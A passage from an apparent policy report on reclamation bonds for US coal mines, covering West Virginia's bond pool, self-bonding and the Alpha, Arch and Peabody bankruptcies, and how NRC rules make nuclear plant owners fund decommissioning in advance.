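The same problem can arise before bankruptcy. OSMRE officials told GAO that it might be difficult to make a struggling operator provide more money without putting it out of business. The operator remains legally responsible for any shortfall, but the regulator may have to sue for the money or find it elsewhere.

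### How a bond pool works

A bond pool makes up the difference when a mine's bond is set below the full cost of reclamation. The pool can be much smaller than the total cost of reclaiming every mine because it only has to pay for mines whose operators default.

Suppose a state has 20 mines, each of which would cost $10 million to reclaim. Every operator posts a $2 million bond and pays a fee on each ton of coal, and the fees have built up a pool of $16 million. If one operator defaults, the state collects the operator's bond and takes $8 million from the pool. The pool can pay for two such defaults without any new income.

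Now suppose that coal prices collapse and four operators default. Their bonds bring in $8 million, but reclamation costs $40 million. The pool needs to cover the remaining $32 million but has only $16 million. If the 16 surviving mines also cut production by a quarter, fee income falls by 40 per cent. The state could raise the fee, but the slump would also have weakened the companies that pay it.

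An ordinary insurer reduces this risk by covering customers in different places and industries, which a coal pool in a single state cannot do.

### West Virginia's Special Reclamation Fund

West Virginia relies heavily on its pool. Since 2001, the state has set bonds at between $1,000 and $5,000 an acre. At the top rate, a bond for 115 acres would be about $575,000, roughly 40 per cent of the bond in the Kansas example. Costs differ between the two states, but the comparison suggests how low the ceiling is.

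The West Virginia Office of the Legislative Auditor's *WV Department of Environmental Protection Division of Mining & Reclamation* (2021) compared bonds with actual reclamation costs at sites that operators had forfeited up to August 2019. Reclamation had cost $358.7 million, and the bonds totalled $35.9 million, or 10 per cent of that cost. The state had recovered $27.2 million, or 7.6 per cent. Bonds were smallest relative to cost at underground mines, at 4.8 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent at surface mines.

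The 10 per cent figure may understate what current bonds would cover, because it is based partly on forfeitures from before 2001, when every bond was $1,000 an acre. The average bond in the state's records is now $2,882 an acre. An actuary estimated in 2019 that future reclamation would cost $6,355 an acre at surface mines and $16,715 at underground mines. On those figures, an average bond would cover about 45 per cent of the cost at a surface mine and 17 per cent at an underground one, and the rest would still have to come from the pool.

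The pool's income comes mainly from a tax of 27.9 cents on each ton of coal, of which 12.9 cents goes to a fund for reclaiming land and 15 cents to a fund for water. The number of operating mines fell from 301 in 2008 to 123 in 2016, before recovering to 162 in 2019. The auditor found that falling production had reduced tax revenue in three of the previous four years, while estimated reclamation costs had risen by 45 per cent between 2013 and 2019. Some companies also failed to pay, and by May 2021, 70 of them owed a total of $5.3 million, which is small compared with the pool's liabilities.

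The actuary projected in 2019 that those liabilities would come to $496.7 million over 20 years for existing permits alone. The state's reclamation funds held about $190 million in March 2021, or 38 per cent of that amount.

The pool could still cover this gap, because the tax continues to bring in money. To raise the missing $307 million over 20 years, the state would need to tax about 55 million tons of coal a year. West Virginia mined 95.6 million tons in 2015, according to GAO. If production stayed well above 55 million tons and defaults came gradually, the tax could cover the existing permits, though it would also have to pay for any defaults on newer ones. Many defaults at once would be harder to cover. In 2020 the state's regulator warned a court that the failure of one company, ERP, could overwhelm the fund.

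The land fund held $35.8 million in March 2021. By July 2024 it had fallen to $9.7 million, according to Rogers (2025). Rogers (2026), a letter from the environment department's chief financial officer, puts it at $16.0 million on 30 September 2025, with $11.7 million left after existing commitments. The water fund grew from $151.6 million in March 2021 to $207.9 million in September 2025, when the two funds together held about $224 million. The department can transfer money from the water fund to the land fund when it needs cash.

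Comparing that total with the $496.7 million projection would be misleading because the projection is now seven years old. Since 2019 the state has spent money on some sites, and new permits have added liabilities. A 2022 state law requires the department to keep a database of reclamation liabilities, including water treatment, at mines it has not yet fully released, according to the Federal Register's *West Virginia Regulatory Program* (2025). Good records would make the next projection more reliable. The auditor had found the department's permit-status records inadequate for judging whether the pool would remain solvent.

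The state also set some bonds lower than its own rules intended. A mine that stays inactive beyond an initial period must have a bond for its full reclamation cost. In December 2020, 61 inactive mines had passed that limit, but only five had such a bond. The auditor estimated that the other 56 would cost about $279 million to reclaim. These mines are a particular risk to the pool because they produce no coal and so pay no coal tax.

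Virginia also has a pool, and like West Virginia's, it was exposed to self-bonds. According to GAO, self-bonds made up about 9 per cent of Virginia's assurances in 2017 and 14 per cent of West Virginia's. If a self-bonded operator fails, its bond may pay nothing, and the pool may have to replace the bond as well as cover the reclamation cost above it. Virginia later stopped accepting self-bonds because of the risk to taxpayers. By 2021 surety bonds made up about 97 per cent of West Virginia's assurances by value, and collateral bonds made up the rest. A single surety had issued two-thirds of the total.

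In Maryland, each operator must post a bond for the full estimated reclamation cost, and the pool pays only if the bond is too small. Maryland's pool therefore protects the state against underestimates, while West Virginia's is supposed to pay much of the reclamation cost even when the estimate is correct.

### The case for pools and smaller bonds

Federal law permits pools partly because Congress wanted states to adapt their programmes to local terrain and mining conditions. A pool can also keep smaller companies in business. The three states with the most forfeitures have many small mines, and state officials told GAO that operators of such mines may have fewer financial resources. Some might be unable to get a full-cost bond even if they intended to reclaim their land.

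Water treatment is a stronger argument for pools. A bond covers only a fixed amount, but treatment costs may continue for as long as the water needs it. West Virginia uses the continuing income from its coal tax to run treatment systems at sites that operators have forfeited. A pool can also pay for pollution that nobody predicted when the regulator set the bond. But this does not explain why operators should post less than the predictable cost of moving earth and replanting.

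Supporters of smaller bonds can also point out that bankrupt companies do not always abandon their mines. Six listed coal companies, together holding 52 per cent of West Virginia's permits, went bankrupt between April 2014 and January 2016. According to a federal report cited by the West Virginia Office of the Legislative Auditor, none of them had forfeited a bond there by 2018. The state had negotiated financial arrangements to avoid forfeiture, and other companies often buy a bankrupt company's mines. Full-cost bonds for all those permits would have tied up a great deal of credit, and the state would not have needed to collect on them in those years.

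Selling a bankrupt coal company's assets can postpone a default rather than prevent it. After its bankruptcy, Patriot Coal sold most of its assets to ERP and Blackhawk Mining. Blackhawk went bankrupt in 2019, and ERP laid off its entire staff in March 2020. The actuary who advises West Virginia's pool now treats permits from bankrupt companies as 30 per cent more likely to end in forfeiture.

A regulator could instead offer smaller bonds only to operators with good records, which would reward careful reclamation. West Virginia has tried a version of this by reducing bonds for companies that win reclamation awards. A company could use one award to reduce its bonds at all its sites, with no time limit. At least 52 companies had reductions, worth $14.3 million in total, and two of them later forfeited a combined 41 permits. At nine of those sites, the state collected $952,880 in bonds but had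 spent $4.5 million on reclamation by August 2019.

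## How coal companies guaranteed their own cleanup, and what the 2015–2016 bankruptcies showed

A bond is worth only what its backer can pay, however carefully the regulator sets the amount. The backer of a self-bond is the mining company or another company that signs with it, so the regulator must judge years in advance whether that company will have money left when the mine closes. Federal rules reduce this judgement to a few accounting tests. States may set stricter tests or refuse self-bonds, and GAO found that only eight states held any in 2017.

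### The federal tests

The tests are in section 800.23 of the federal coal rules, described here as in force in July 2026 (eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations). A company must have operated continuously for at least five years. It must submit its latest annual accounts, with an independent accountant's audit or review opinion, and unaudited accounts for any later quarters. It must also qualify by one of three routes.

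| Route | What the company must show | Must it also meet the two ratios? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit rating | A rating of A or higher from Moody's or Standard and Poor's on its most recent issue of debt | No |
| Net worth | Tangible net worth of at least $10 million | Yes |
| Fixed assets | Fixed assets in the United States of at least $20 million | Yes |

The two ratios are:

- total liabilities no more than 2.5 times net worth
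- current assets at least 1.2 times current liabilities

Net worth is total assets minus total liabilities, and tangible net worth leaves out items such as goodwill and patent rights. Current assets are cash and whatever the company expects to turn into cash or use up within about a year. Current liabilities are debts it expects to pay in that period. Fixed assets are plant and equipment, but not land or unmined coal.

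Whichever route the company takes, its self-bonds for coal mines, including any it is applying for, may not exceed 25 per cent of its tangible net worth in the United States.

A company with $700 million of assets, all tangible and in the United States, and $500 million of liabilities would have a net worth of $200 million. Its liabilities would be exactly 2.5 times its net worth, and it could self-bond up to $50 million. If its assets lost a tenth of their value, its net worth would fall by 35 per cent, to $130 million. Its liabilities would then be 3.8 times its net worth, and its self-bonding limit would fall to $32.5 million.

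Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company that no longer meets the financial tests must tell the regulator immediately and post another kind of bond within 90 days. If it does not post one in time, it must stop extracting coal and start reclaiming the land, as it would if its surety had failed. The regulator may ask for updated accounts every year but does not have to.

### Why OSMRE chose simple tests

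The first federal rule, from 1979, was much stricter. It limited self-bonds to one-sixth of net worth, roughly the ratio that sureties used, and required a mortgage or other claim on property worth at least as much as the bond. Coal trade associations sued, arguing that the rules unduly favoured large operators, and settled with the government in December 1981. OSMRE suspended most of the rule that month and issued the present tests in August 1983, which dropped the mortgage requirement and raised the limit to one-quarter.

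OSMRE said in the Federal Register notice announcing the 1983 rule that it wanted a system states could run without employing experts in financial analysis. The Environmental Protection Agency had already compared bankrupt and solvent firms to find which financial ratios best predicted failure. OSMRE adopted two of those ratios and loosened them slightly, partly to fit the averages for coal companies of the relevant size.

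The ratios were supposed to warn regulators early enough to demand a replacement for the self-bonds while the company was still strong enough to obtain a surety bond. If the company failed anyway, the cap was meant to provide a cushion, because the company's tangible net worth had been at least four times its self-bonds.

One commenter called the proposed tests "foolhardy", arguing that high net worth did not mean a company had money free of other claims. The commenter also said that the Blue Coal Company had gone bankrupt even though it would probably have passed the tests. OSMRE added the ratios after receiving comments on the proposal, but it refused to require collateral. It conceded that in a bankruptcy the regulator would probably be an unsecured creditor and might have to accept less than full payment, but argued that companies able to pass the tests were unlikely to go bankrupt.

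A four-to-one ratio of net worth to self-bonds protects the state less than it appears to, because net worth is an accounting value and a failed company's assets may sell for much less. Suppose the company in the example fails with $50 million of self-bonds, and its $700 million of assets sell for 60 per cent of their stated value, or $420 million. Lenders with a prior claim on the assets take $300 million, leaving $120 million to cover $200 million of other debts and the state's $50 million claim. If the state ranks equally with the other remaining creditors, it gets 48 cents on the dollar, or $24 million.

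OSMRE also treated coal reserves inconsistently. It excluded unmined coal from the fixed-asset test because the coal is hard to sell and its value depends on the market. Its definition of tangible net worth has no such exclusion, so the reserves still count when the 25 per cent cap is calculated. A slump in the coal market can therefore reduce a company's tangible net worth just as it makes bankruptcy more likely.

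### How weak companies passed

The tests for self-bonding measure a company's past financial condition. According to the American Geosciences Institute (2016), Wyoming reapproved Arch Coal's self-bonding in September 2015. Arch filed for bankruptcy four months later. Annual accounts are a poor guide to any company, including an AI developer, whose prospects can change within months.

Squillace's *Reclamation Liability under the Surface Mining Control & Reclamation Act (SMCRA)* quotes a February 2015 OSMRE fact sheet about Arch and Peabody Energy. OSMRE accepted that the two parent companies might not meet the requirements for self-bonding, but their wholly owned subsidiaries had guaranteed the bonds, and those subsidiaries did qualify. OSMRE considered the practice fully legal. Less than a year later, Arch and its subsidiary filed for bankruptcy, and Peabody soon followed.

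Suppose a parent has borrowed $3 billion and is close to default. It owns a mining subsidiary with $1 billion of tangible assets, $400 million of liabilities and enough cash to meet the second ratio. The subsidiary's net worth is $600 million, so it passes easily on its own accounts and can guarantee $150 million of self-bonds. The parent then takes $300 million out of the subsidiary to pay its lenders. The subsidiary's cap falls to $75 million, but it has already guaranteed $150 million.

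GAO found that a subsidiary applying to self-bond did not have to submit any information about its parent's finances. OSMRE officials said that even a regulator who knew the parent was in trouble would find it difficult to refuse the subsidiary, because eligibility depends on the company that applies. In its 1983 notice, however, OSMRE had said regulators needed discretion to turn down an applicant that met the general qualifications. A state that used this discretion would still have had to defend its decision against a company that had passed every published test.

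The 1983 rule accepted only parent companies as guarantors, because OSMRE reasoned that a company without control over the mine could not influence its management or quickly supply money and staff. OSMRE removed this restriction in *Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* (1988), so a guarantor still has to pass the financial tests but no longer needs any power over how the mine operates.

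The cap covers a company's self-bonds nationwide, but the Interstate Mining Compact Commission told GAO that decisions on self-bonds generally concern activity within one state. If a company's tangible net worth is $800 million, its national limit is $200 million. Three states could each accept $150 million, believing the company was within its limit, when its total was $450 million.

These weaknesses suggest that regulators need financial expertise to apply the tests. OSMRE officials told GAO that large coal companies' structures had become so complex that regulators often needed experts.

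### Alpha, Arch and Peabody in Wyoming

The three largest US coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch and Peabody, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. In Wyoming, self-bonds covered about $1.7 billion of their reclamation obligations.

In 2015 Wyoming's regulator decided that Alpha no longer qualified to self-bond and ordered it, under the 90-day rule, to replace a $411 million self-bond. Alpha entered bankruptcy without replacing it. (GAO does not name the company, but Squillace gives the same amount for Alpha.)

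Under the federal rules, Alpha should then have stopped mining. Wyoming let it continue without valid financial assurance because the state thought reclamation was more likely if the mines kept earning money. Wyoming agreed not to enforce the bonding rules until Alpha had reorganised its debts. In return, the state received a $61 million "superpriority" claim, which would have put it ahead of other creditors for that amount if Alpha had gone into liquidation. Alpha replaced the self-bond as part of its bankruptcy settlement, about 17 months after the original order.

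Arch and Peabody offered Wyoming similar proportions of what they owed.

| Company | Self-bonded obligations in Wyoming | Amount promised to the state | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $411 million | $61 million | 15 per cent |
| Arch | $486 million | $75 million | 15 per cent |
| Peabody | about $790 million | $127 million | 16 per cent |
| **Total** | **about $1,687 million** | **$263 million** | **16 per cent** |

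The figures for Arch and Peabody come from Squillace, who puts Alpha's promise at $67 million, slightly higher than the GAO figure used in the table. On either figure, a liquidation would have left the state pursuing more than four-fifths of the money through the bankruptcy courts.

Squillace, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that these agreements violated the 1977 Act, because the Act requires a bond for the full cost of reclamation. He thinks a mine still producing coal should post a full bond or close. If its owner cannot afford the bond, the government could at least make faster reclamation a condition of further mining. Wyoming's agreement with Alpha postponed enforcement without requiring a full bond in the meantime.

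Closing the mines would also have been risky, because it would have cut off the revenue that might pay for reclamation and left Wyoming with a self-bond from a bankrupt company. Wyoming's decision not to close them was defensible by that point, but the state was in that position because it had accepted a guarantee that depended on the company's survival.

The three companies survived, and the public did not face the large bill that critics had feared. By October 2017, according to an Interior Department review that GAO cites, all three had completed their reorganisation plans and had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. *Groups release statement on new self-bonding policy*, from the Western Organization of Resource Councils, a campaign group, put Wyoming's self-bonds at nearly $2 billion in August 2016. By 2017 the state held $426 million in self-bonds and $1.64 billion in surety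 bonds.

This outcome supports Wyoming's decision to let Alpha keep operating, but it is weaker support for relying on the self-bond. If Alpha had shut down during those 17 months, the state would have had the priority claim and whatever it could recover from the bankrupt estate. A sound surety bond for the same amount would have given the state a claim on a solvent insurer throughout.

### How large the exposure was

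Published totals for the self-bonds at risk range from about $2 billion to $3.6 billion, partly because they count different things.

The lowest estimate comes from OSMRE's *Policy Advisory* (August 2016), which said the three companies had held approximately $2 billion of self-bonds. GAO repeated that figure in 2018. WORC's *Now is the time to end self bonding* gives $2.3 billion as the amount the same three companies had pledged. Neither source gives a breakdown that would explain the difference, but the date of the count matters because companies can replace bonds or reduce them as they reclaim land. Another estimate, of more than $2.4 billion, covers "several" large bankrupt coal companies, so it may include more than three.

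The highest figure comes from the environmental group NRDC, whose *Federal Government Urges State to end “Self-Bonding” for Coal Companies* attributed more than $3.6 billion of self-bonds in ten states to the three companies. That is probably the total for the whole industry, because state data from about the same time put all outstanding self-bonds, including those of solvent companies, at roughly $3.86 billion in eleven states.

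The three companies had therefore most plausibly promised $2 billion to $2.5 billion for cleanup, including about $1.7 billion in Wyoming. All these figures measure the companies' promises. A state could have lost less if a new owner had reclaimed some of the land, or more if some of the bonds were too small for the work, as many forfeited bonds have been.

### The case for keeping self-bonds

Supporters of self-bonding argue that a company with ample assets gains little from paying a surety to guarantee a promise it can keep itself, and that its customers may end up paying the premium. McKim (2018) reported that Rocky Mountain Power, a utility that owns a mine in Wyoming, objected that reform would raise its customers' rates. If a surety charged 1 per cent a year, a $100 million bond would cost $1 million annually, which is a real expense for a utility's customers but small compared with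 the obligation it secures.

An administrator at Wyoming's Department of Environmental Quality told McKim that no form of bond is completely secure. Sureties can fail too, and a self-bond from a highly rated utility might well be safer than a surety bond from a weak insurer, especially one that has guaranteed many mines in the same region.

The companies that still self-bonded after the bankruptcies were also stronger than those that had failed. Even WORC, which wants to abolish self-bonding, acknowledged that they had good credit ratings. By the end of the bankruptcies, the failed companies had replaced their bonds, which is at least consistent with the industry's view that a reorganised coal company can still meet its obligations.

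The weakness in this defence is that a company may struggle to switch to another form of assurance in time. A company with a good rating can usually buy a surety bond but doesn't need one while self-bonding is allowed. By the time it fails the tests, a surety may refuse to issue a bond or demand collateral the company cannot spare. Some of the people GAO interviewed noted that ordering a replacement, like ordering a larger bond, could also push a struggling company closer to failure.

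The federal Bureau of Land Management had faced the same choice over hardrock mines, which produce metals such as copper and gold, and ended self-bonding for them in 2001 after some operators went bankrupt. It judged self-bonds less secure than other assurances, especially where commodity prices fluctuate, and reasoned that companies strong enough to self-bond should have little trouble obtaining another form of assurance. If that is right, ending self-bonding costs strong companies a premium but reduces the public's exposure if those companies later weaken.

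GAO reached a similar conclusion in March 2018 and recommended that Congress consider amending the 1977 Act to eliminate self-bonding. It had compared federal rules for coal, hardrock mining, onshore oil and gas, wind and solar power, and only the coal rules allowed self-bonds. Because the Act expressly lets states decide whether to accept self-bonds, OSMRE could tighten its tests but not remove the risk entirely. The Interior Department neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation.

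### Policy since 2016

OSMRE had first issued an advisory in August 2016, which did not change the regulations and left the states to decide whether to follow it. The agency urged them to check whether existing guarantors still qualified and to accept no new self-bonds until the coal market had stabilised, which it did not expect before 2021. It also proposed that companies emerging from bankruptcy wait five years before applying to self-bond again.

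A binding change then seemed likely. In March 2016 the environmental group WildEarth Guardians petitioned OSMRE to bar companies with a history of insolvency, and their subsidiaries, from self-bonding. According to OSMRE's summary, the petition complained that the rules let regulators accept guarantees from subsidiaries. OSMRE (2016) granted the petition that September and promised to start work on a new rule, although it did not intend to propose the specific changes the group had requested. According to World Coal's *OSMRE to begin rulemaking on self-bonding for coal mines*, the agency acknowledged that recent conditions had exposed the limits of the existing rule.

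After the new administration issued an executive order on domestic energy production in 2017, the Interior Department withdrew the advisory and announced in October that it was reconsidering whether to change the bonding rules at all. The thresholds, ratios and 25 per cent cap set in 1983 were still in force in July 2026. Inflation has reduced the real value of the $10 million and $20 million thresholds, so they now exclude fewer companies.

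Congress has not acted either. A bill to abolish self-bonding, the Coal Cleanup Taxpayer Protection Act, went to a House committee in April 2024 and got no further. In February 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open and found no bill in the current Congress to carry it out.

Some states acted on their own. Virginia stopped accepting self-bonds, and by early 2018 Wyoming was considering stricter criteria. The amount of self-bonding also fell quickly as the bankrupt companies replaced their self-bonds. WORC told McKim that it was 78 per cent lower in 2018 than in 2015.

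The most recent detailed national count appears to be GAO's, from 2017, when self-bonds totalled $1.16 billion. Wyoming held $426 million, Texas $250 million, North Dakota $211 million, West Virginia $140 million and Colorado $91 million, with smaller amounts in Virginia, Alaska and Missouri. Self-bonds made up about 63 per cent of North Dakota's coal assurances but 21 per cent of Wyoming's. The total has probably changed, and West Virginia no longer held any self-bonds by 2021.

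Ending new self-bonds does not necessarily remove old ones. Virginia Conservation Network's *Reclaiming Coal Mines*, a 2026 campaign document, reports that A&G Coal's self-bonds still leave Virginia's bond pool with $190 million of liability. The figure is probably the reclamation cost the pool might have to cover, since the face value of all self-bonds in the state was only about $25 million in 2017. The group wants A&G to prove it can pay for the reclamation or post bonds that cover the full cost.

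Federal oversight of the remaining self-bonds may be getting harder. In November 2026, GAO reported that OSMRE's staff had fallen from 408 in 2024 to 265 in May 2026, and that the agency had not issued its legally required annual report since 2020.

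## How nuclear plants set decommissioning money aside in advance

Before a US nuclear reactor starts up, its owner must show how it will pay for decommissioning. Most owners build up a fund while the plant is earning money, whereas a coal company that self-bonds sets no money aside for reclamation. The decommissioning fund is separate from owners' accident insurance.

### The permitted methods

Section 50.75 of the federal nuclear rules, the NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, lets an owner use one or more of the following methods.

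| Method | How it works | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Prepayment | Before the plant starts up, or before a new owner takes over the licence, the owner deposits enough to cover the cost by the time of shutdown | The account must be outside the owner's control |
| External sinking fund | The owner makes regular deposits until shutdown | The account must be outside the owner's control, and only an owner that can recover the cost from electricity customers may rely on this method alone |
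| Surety bond, letter of credit or insurance | A third party promises to pay | The money must go into a decommissioning trust |
| Parent guarantee | A parent company promises to pay | The parent must pass a financial test |
| Owner's own guarantee | The owner promises to pay | The owner must pass a financial test and have no majority shareholder company |
| Customer contracts | Buyers of the electricity agree to pay for decommissioning | They must pay even if the reactor is not running |

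The condition on an owner's own guarantee excludes a subsidiary whose own accounts look sound while its parent is in financial trouble, as was the case with some coal subsidiaries.

The rules also cover bonds that expire before decommissioning is finished. A surety bond must renew automatically unless the surety gives at least 90 days' notice. If the owner does not provide an acceptable replacement within 30 days of receiving a cancellation notice, the surety must pay the full amount into the trust before the bond expires, without anyone having to prove that the owner has defaulted.

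Trust funds are the most common way to set decommissioning money aside, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2012). A reactor may run for 60 years, and its owner then normally has up to 60 more to finish decommissioning. According to NRC's *Decommissioning Funding Assurance* (2009), a guarantee is useful only if the guarantor survives that long, whereas a trust already holds the money, which the law protects for cleanup.

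Before decommissioning begins, the trustee must generally give the NRC 30 working days' notice of any payment from the fund other than its running costs, and the NRC can object. An owner that is not a regulated utility may not manage the fund's investments day to day. Its trustee may not buy securities of companies that own reactors directly, and may hold no more than 10 per cent of the fund in them indirectly. This limit makes it less likely that a slump in nuclear power will ruin both the owner and its fund, as a coal slump can ruin both mining companies and their bond pool. GAO found in 2012 that the NRC had not reviewed whether owners were complying with its investment limits.

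### The minimum amount

The NRC sets a minimum for each reactor by taking a base sum in January 1986 dollars and adjusting it for changes in cost since then. The base sum depends on the type of reactor and its thermal power, P, the heat it produces in megawatts. A pressurised-water reactor (PWR) keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. A boiling-water reactor (BWR) sends steam from the reactor straight to the turbine, so more of the plant becomes radioactive and the base sum is higher.

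| Thermal power | PWR, $ million | BWR, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,200 MW | 85.6 | 114.8 |
| 1,200 to 3,400 MW | 75 + 0.0088P | 104 + 0.009P |
| 3,400 MW or more | 105 | 135 |

The owner then multiplies the base sum by an adjustment factor:

0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B

L, E and B are the current costs of labour, energy and waste burial, each divided by its January 1986 cost. The labour term also covers materials and services, and the energy term includes waste transport.

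Short and Toyooka's draft *Report on Waste Burial Charges*, written for the NRC as a guide to the formula, explains that the weights come from cost studies of one reference PWR and one reference BWR. Labour, materials and services made up 64 per cent of the cost for the PWR and 66 per cent for the BWR. Energy and transport together made up 14 per cent for the PWR and 12 per cent for the BWR, and burial made up 22 per cent for both. The NRC averaged the two sets of figures to get the weights.

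Farley Unit 2 is a PWR in Alabama. The NRC's published figures imply a thermal power of about 2,821 megawatts, so its base sum is:

75 + (0.0088 × 2,821) = $99.8 million

Alabama is not in a group of states that has its own burial site, so the calculation uses the burial factor for plants that send their waste to Utah and Texas. The other factors are for early 2024.

| Cost | Weight | Current cost relative to 1986 | Contribution to the factor |
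|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.65 | 3.20 | 2.08 |
| Energy | 0.13 | 3.37 | 0.44 |
| Waste burial | 0.22 | 12.41 | 2.73 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **5.25** |

Multiplying $99.8 million by 5.25 gives a minimum of about $524 million for Farley Unit 2. NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* lists the minimum as $522.3 million. Southern Nuclear, the plant's operator, reported $523.6 million in its *Report on Status of Decommissioning Funding* (2025), using labour and energy prices from later in 2024. The unit's trust fund held $686.9 million at the end of 2024, nearly a third more than the minimum.

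Waste burial was 22 per cent of the cost in 1986 but is now more than half of the minimum, so the minimum depends heavily on the rates at a few disposal sites. It is $416 million for each of the two reactors at Comanche Peak in Texas, which can use that state's site at local rates. It is $549 million for each of the largest PWRs in nearby southern states without such access.

A cut in burial prices can also lower the minimum quickly. The burial factor that applies to Farley fell from 13.71 in 2022 to 12.41 in 2024, mainly because the Utah site reduced its charges. With labour and energy costs unchanged, that would cut the minimum for Farley Unit 2 by about $29 million. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC report updates decommissioning cost guidance* (2025) reported that the NRC expected minimum amounts to be lower on average than in 2023.

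### Reports, assumed growth and shortfalls

Owners of operating reactors report to the NRC on their decommissioning funds by 31 March every second year, or every year if the plant is within five years of closing or is involved in a merger. Owners of closed reactors report every year. Each report on an operating reactor gives the amount required, the fund's balance at the end of the previous year, the contributions still to come and the assumptions about future costs and earnings.

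If the balance is below the required amount, NRC staff project how much it will grow. Owners may normally assume a return of up to 2 per cent a year after inflation, or more if the authority that sets their electricity rates allows it. Alabama's regulator has approved 2.5 per cent for Farley, based on earnings of 7 per cent a year and cost increases of 4.5 per cent.

Farley Unit 2 had about 16 and a quarter years left on its licence when Southern Nuclear reported. Without further contributions, the $687 million set aside for its decommissioning would grow to about $948 million in 2024 dollars by the end of the licence at 2 per cent annual real growth, or $1,026 million at 2.5 per cent. The owner plans to contribute $402,004 a year, compared with about $17 million of assumed real growth in the first year.

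An owner that relies on the NRC's formula can count this growth until the reactor shuts down, plus some growth during the first seven years of dismantling. An owner that uses a cost estimate for its own site can also count growth throughout a planned period of safe storage, when the closed reactor is supervised while its radioactivity declines. The site-specific estimate must be at least as high as the formula amount, but the fund may have decades longer to reach it.

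SECY-26-0017, the NRC staff's February 2026 paper to the commissioners, states that if a report shows a shortfall, the owner must correct it by the time the next report is due, whether through contributions, a parent guarantee or growth in the fund. GAO described a less strict requirement in 2012, when NRC guidance gave owners two or five years to correct a shortfall, depending on the type of owner.

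Once decommissioning has begun, the owner must make up any shortfall when it files its annual report. If a reactor closes early, the NRC decides case by case how long the owner has to collect the missing money. Early closure is the hardest case for a sinking fund because the owner loses both the plant's revenue and the remaining years of contributions.

### The results for 2024

SECY-26-0017, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper, reports no shortfalls at the 94 operating reactors, whose decommissioning funds held about $84 billion at the end of 2024. The 23 reactors in decommissioning had another $11.5 billion, and all their owners had either enough money or additional financial assurance.

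The NRC's table for operating reactors supports much of this favourable picture. At the end of 2024, 70 of the 94 reactors had at least the amount required, and the funds together held nearly one and a half times the total requirement of about $57 billion. However, a surplus at one reactor does not cover a shortfall at another, and the remaining 24 met the requirement because the NRC counts future contributions and fund growth.

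Vogtle Unit 4 in Georgia, for example, is one of the newest US reactors, and its decommissioning fund held $24.3 million, or 4 per cent of its minimum. The NRC projects that the fund will hold more than $1 billion by 2063, in 2024 dollars. That is a reasonable plan for a plant that can charge its customers for another 38 years, but the fund would cover very little of the decommissioning cost if the plant had to close next year.

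Only two operating reactors, Perry and Beaver Valley Unit 1, had projected balances at shutdown below the amount required. Perry's gap was small, but Beaver Valley Unit 1, in Pennsylvania, had a projected balance of $415 million in 2036 against a site-specific estimate of $921 million. The NRC found no shortfall because it also considers growth after shutdown. If the owner withdrew nothing, $415 million would take about 40 years to reach $921 million at a real return of 2 per cent. At 1 per cent it would take about 80 years, which exceeds the normal 60-year limit for decommissioning.

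Some closed reactors also depend on future fund growth or outside support. The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Power Reactor Licensees in Decommissioning* gives fund balances for 21 of the 23 reactors, and six of those balances were smaller than the estimated cost of the remaining work. Fermi Unit 1 in Michigan had $3.1 million for work estimated to cost $27.5 million. A $35 million guarantee from DTE Energy covered the gap.

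### Whether the minimum is enough

NRC staff describe the formula as assurance that owners have "the bulk of the funds" for decommissioning a plant, and say it does not give the actual cost. It excludes the cost of removing and disposing of spent fuel and of demolishing buildings that are not radioactive.

GAO tested the formula in 2012 by comparing it with site-specific estimates for 12 reactors. The formula produced 57 to 76 per cent of the site-specific figure at five reactors and 84 to 103 per cent at the other seven. The largest gap was at Indian Point Unit 3 in New York, where the formula gave $474.2 million and the owner estimated $836.45 million, according to a press report summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *N.R.C. Skimps on Financial Oversight, Audit Says*.

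GAO looked at only twelve reactors, chosen because both estimates were available for the same year, so its results can't show how far the formula falls short across the industry. Still, a minimum that covers 57 per cent of the expected cost at one reactor and all of it at another is a poor guide to whether a particular fund is large enough. GAO recommended that the NRC define "the bulk". The NRC declined, arguing that its wider system of regulation made a definition unnecessary.

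The formula's age may explain part of the gap. The underlying studies date from 1978 and 1980, before the industry had much experience dismantling large reactors. According to a later NRC reassessment, researchers updated the cost studies between 1993 and 1996, but the agency did not use the results to revise the formula. Adjusting the formula with price indices updates the cost of each task without adding work that the original studies left out.

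In the 2025 reports, owners used site-specific estimates for four operating reactors, ranging from $921 million to $1.38 billion. The highest, for Fermi Unit 2, was about twice the formula amount for the largest boiling-water reactors in the Midwest. The typical gap between a site-specific estimate and the formula amount is probably smaller, since owners cannot use a site-specific estimate that is lower than the formula amount. Many funds hold far more than the minimum, which gives them some protection if the formula is too low.

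In a review of trust fund oversight for the NRC's inspector general, Nuehring (2025) compared actual and estimated costs in 62 annual reports from 2020 to 2024 for reactors in decommissioning. Actual costs were higher in 49 of the reports, and 11 of those included no explanation. These results suggest that owners should not treat a small surplus as safe. They do not show that four-fifths of projects will exceed their total budgets, because a high figure for one year can mean that the owner did some work early.

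Nuehring, a partner at the accounting firm Crowe, also reviewed how the NRC monitors withdrawals. In 2023 and 2024, NRC inspectors found four cases in which owners had spent trust money on activities unrelated to decommissioning. They had spent $266,000 in total, a tiny fraction of the funds. But the inspectors had no financial training, and the agency's financial staff rarely used the spot checks available to them, so other misuse could have gone unnoticed. Nuehring judged the NRC's oversight adequate overall but recommended closer checks on how owners spend the money.

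### The shortfalls of 2008

Rising markets also account for much of the present surplus. Funds for operating reactors held $35.8 billion at the end of 2006, about 84 per cent of the total minimum, but had fallen to $31.3 billion, or 67 per cent, by the end of 2008. The NRC's *2009 Summary of Decommissioning Funding Status Reports for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) found shortfalls at 27 of the 104 reactors then operating, totalling more than $2.4 billion.

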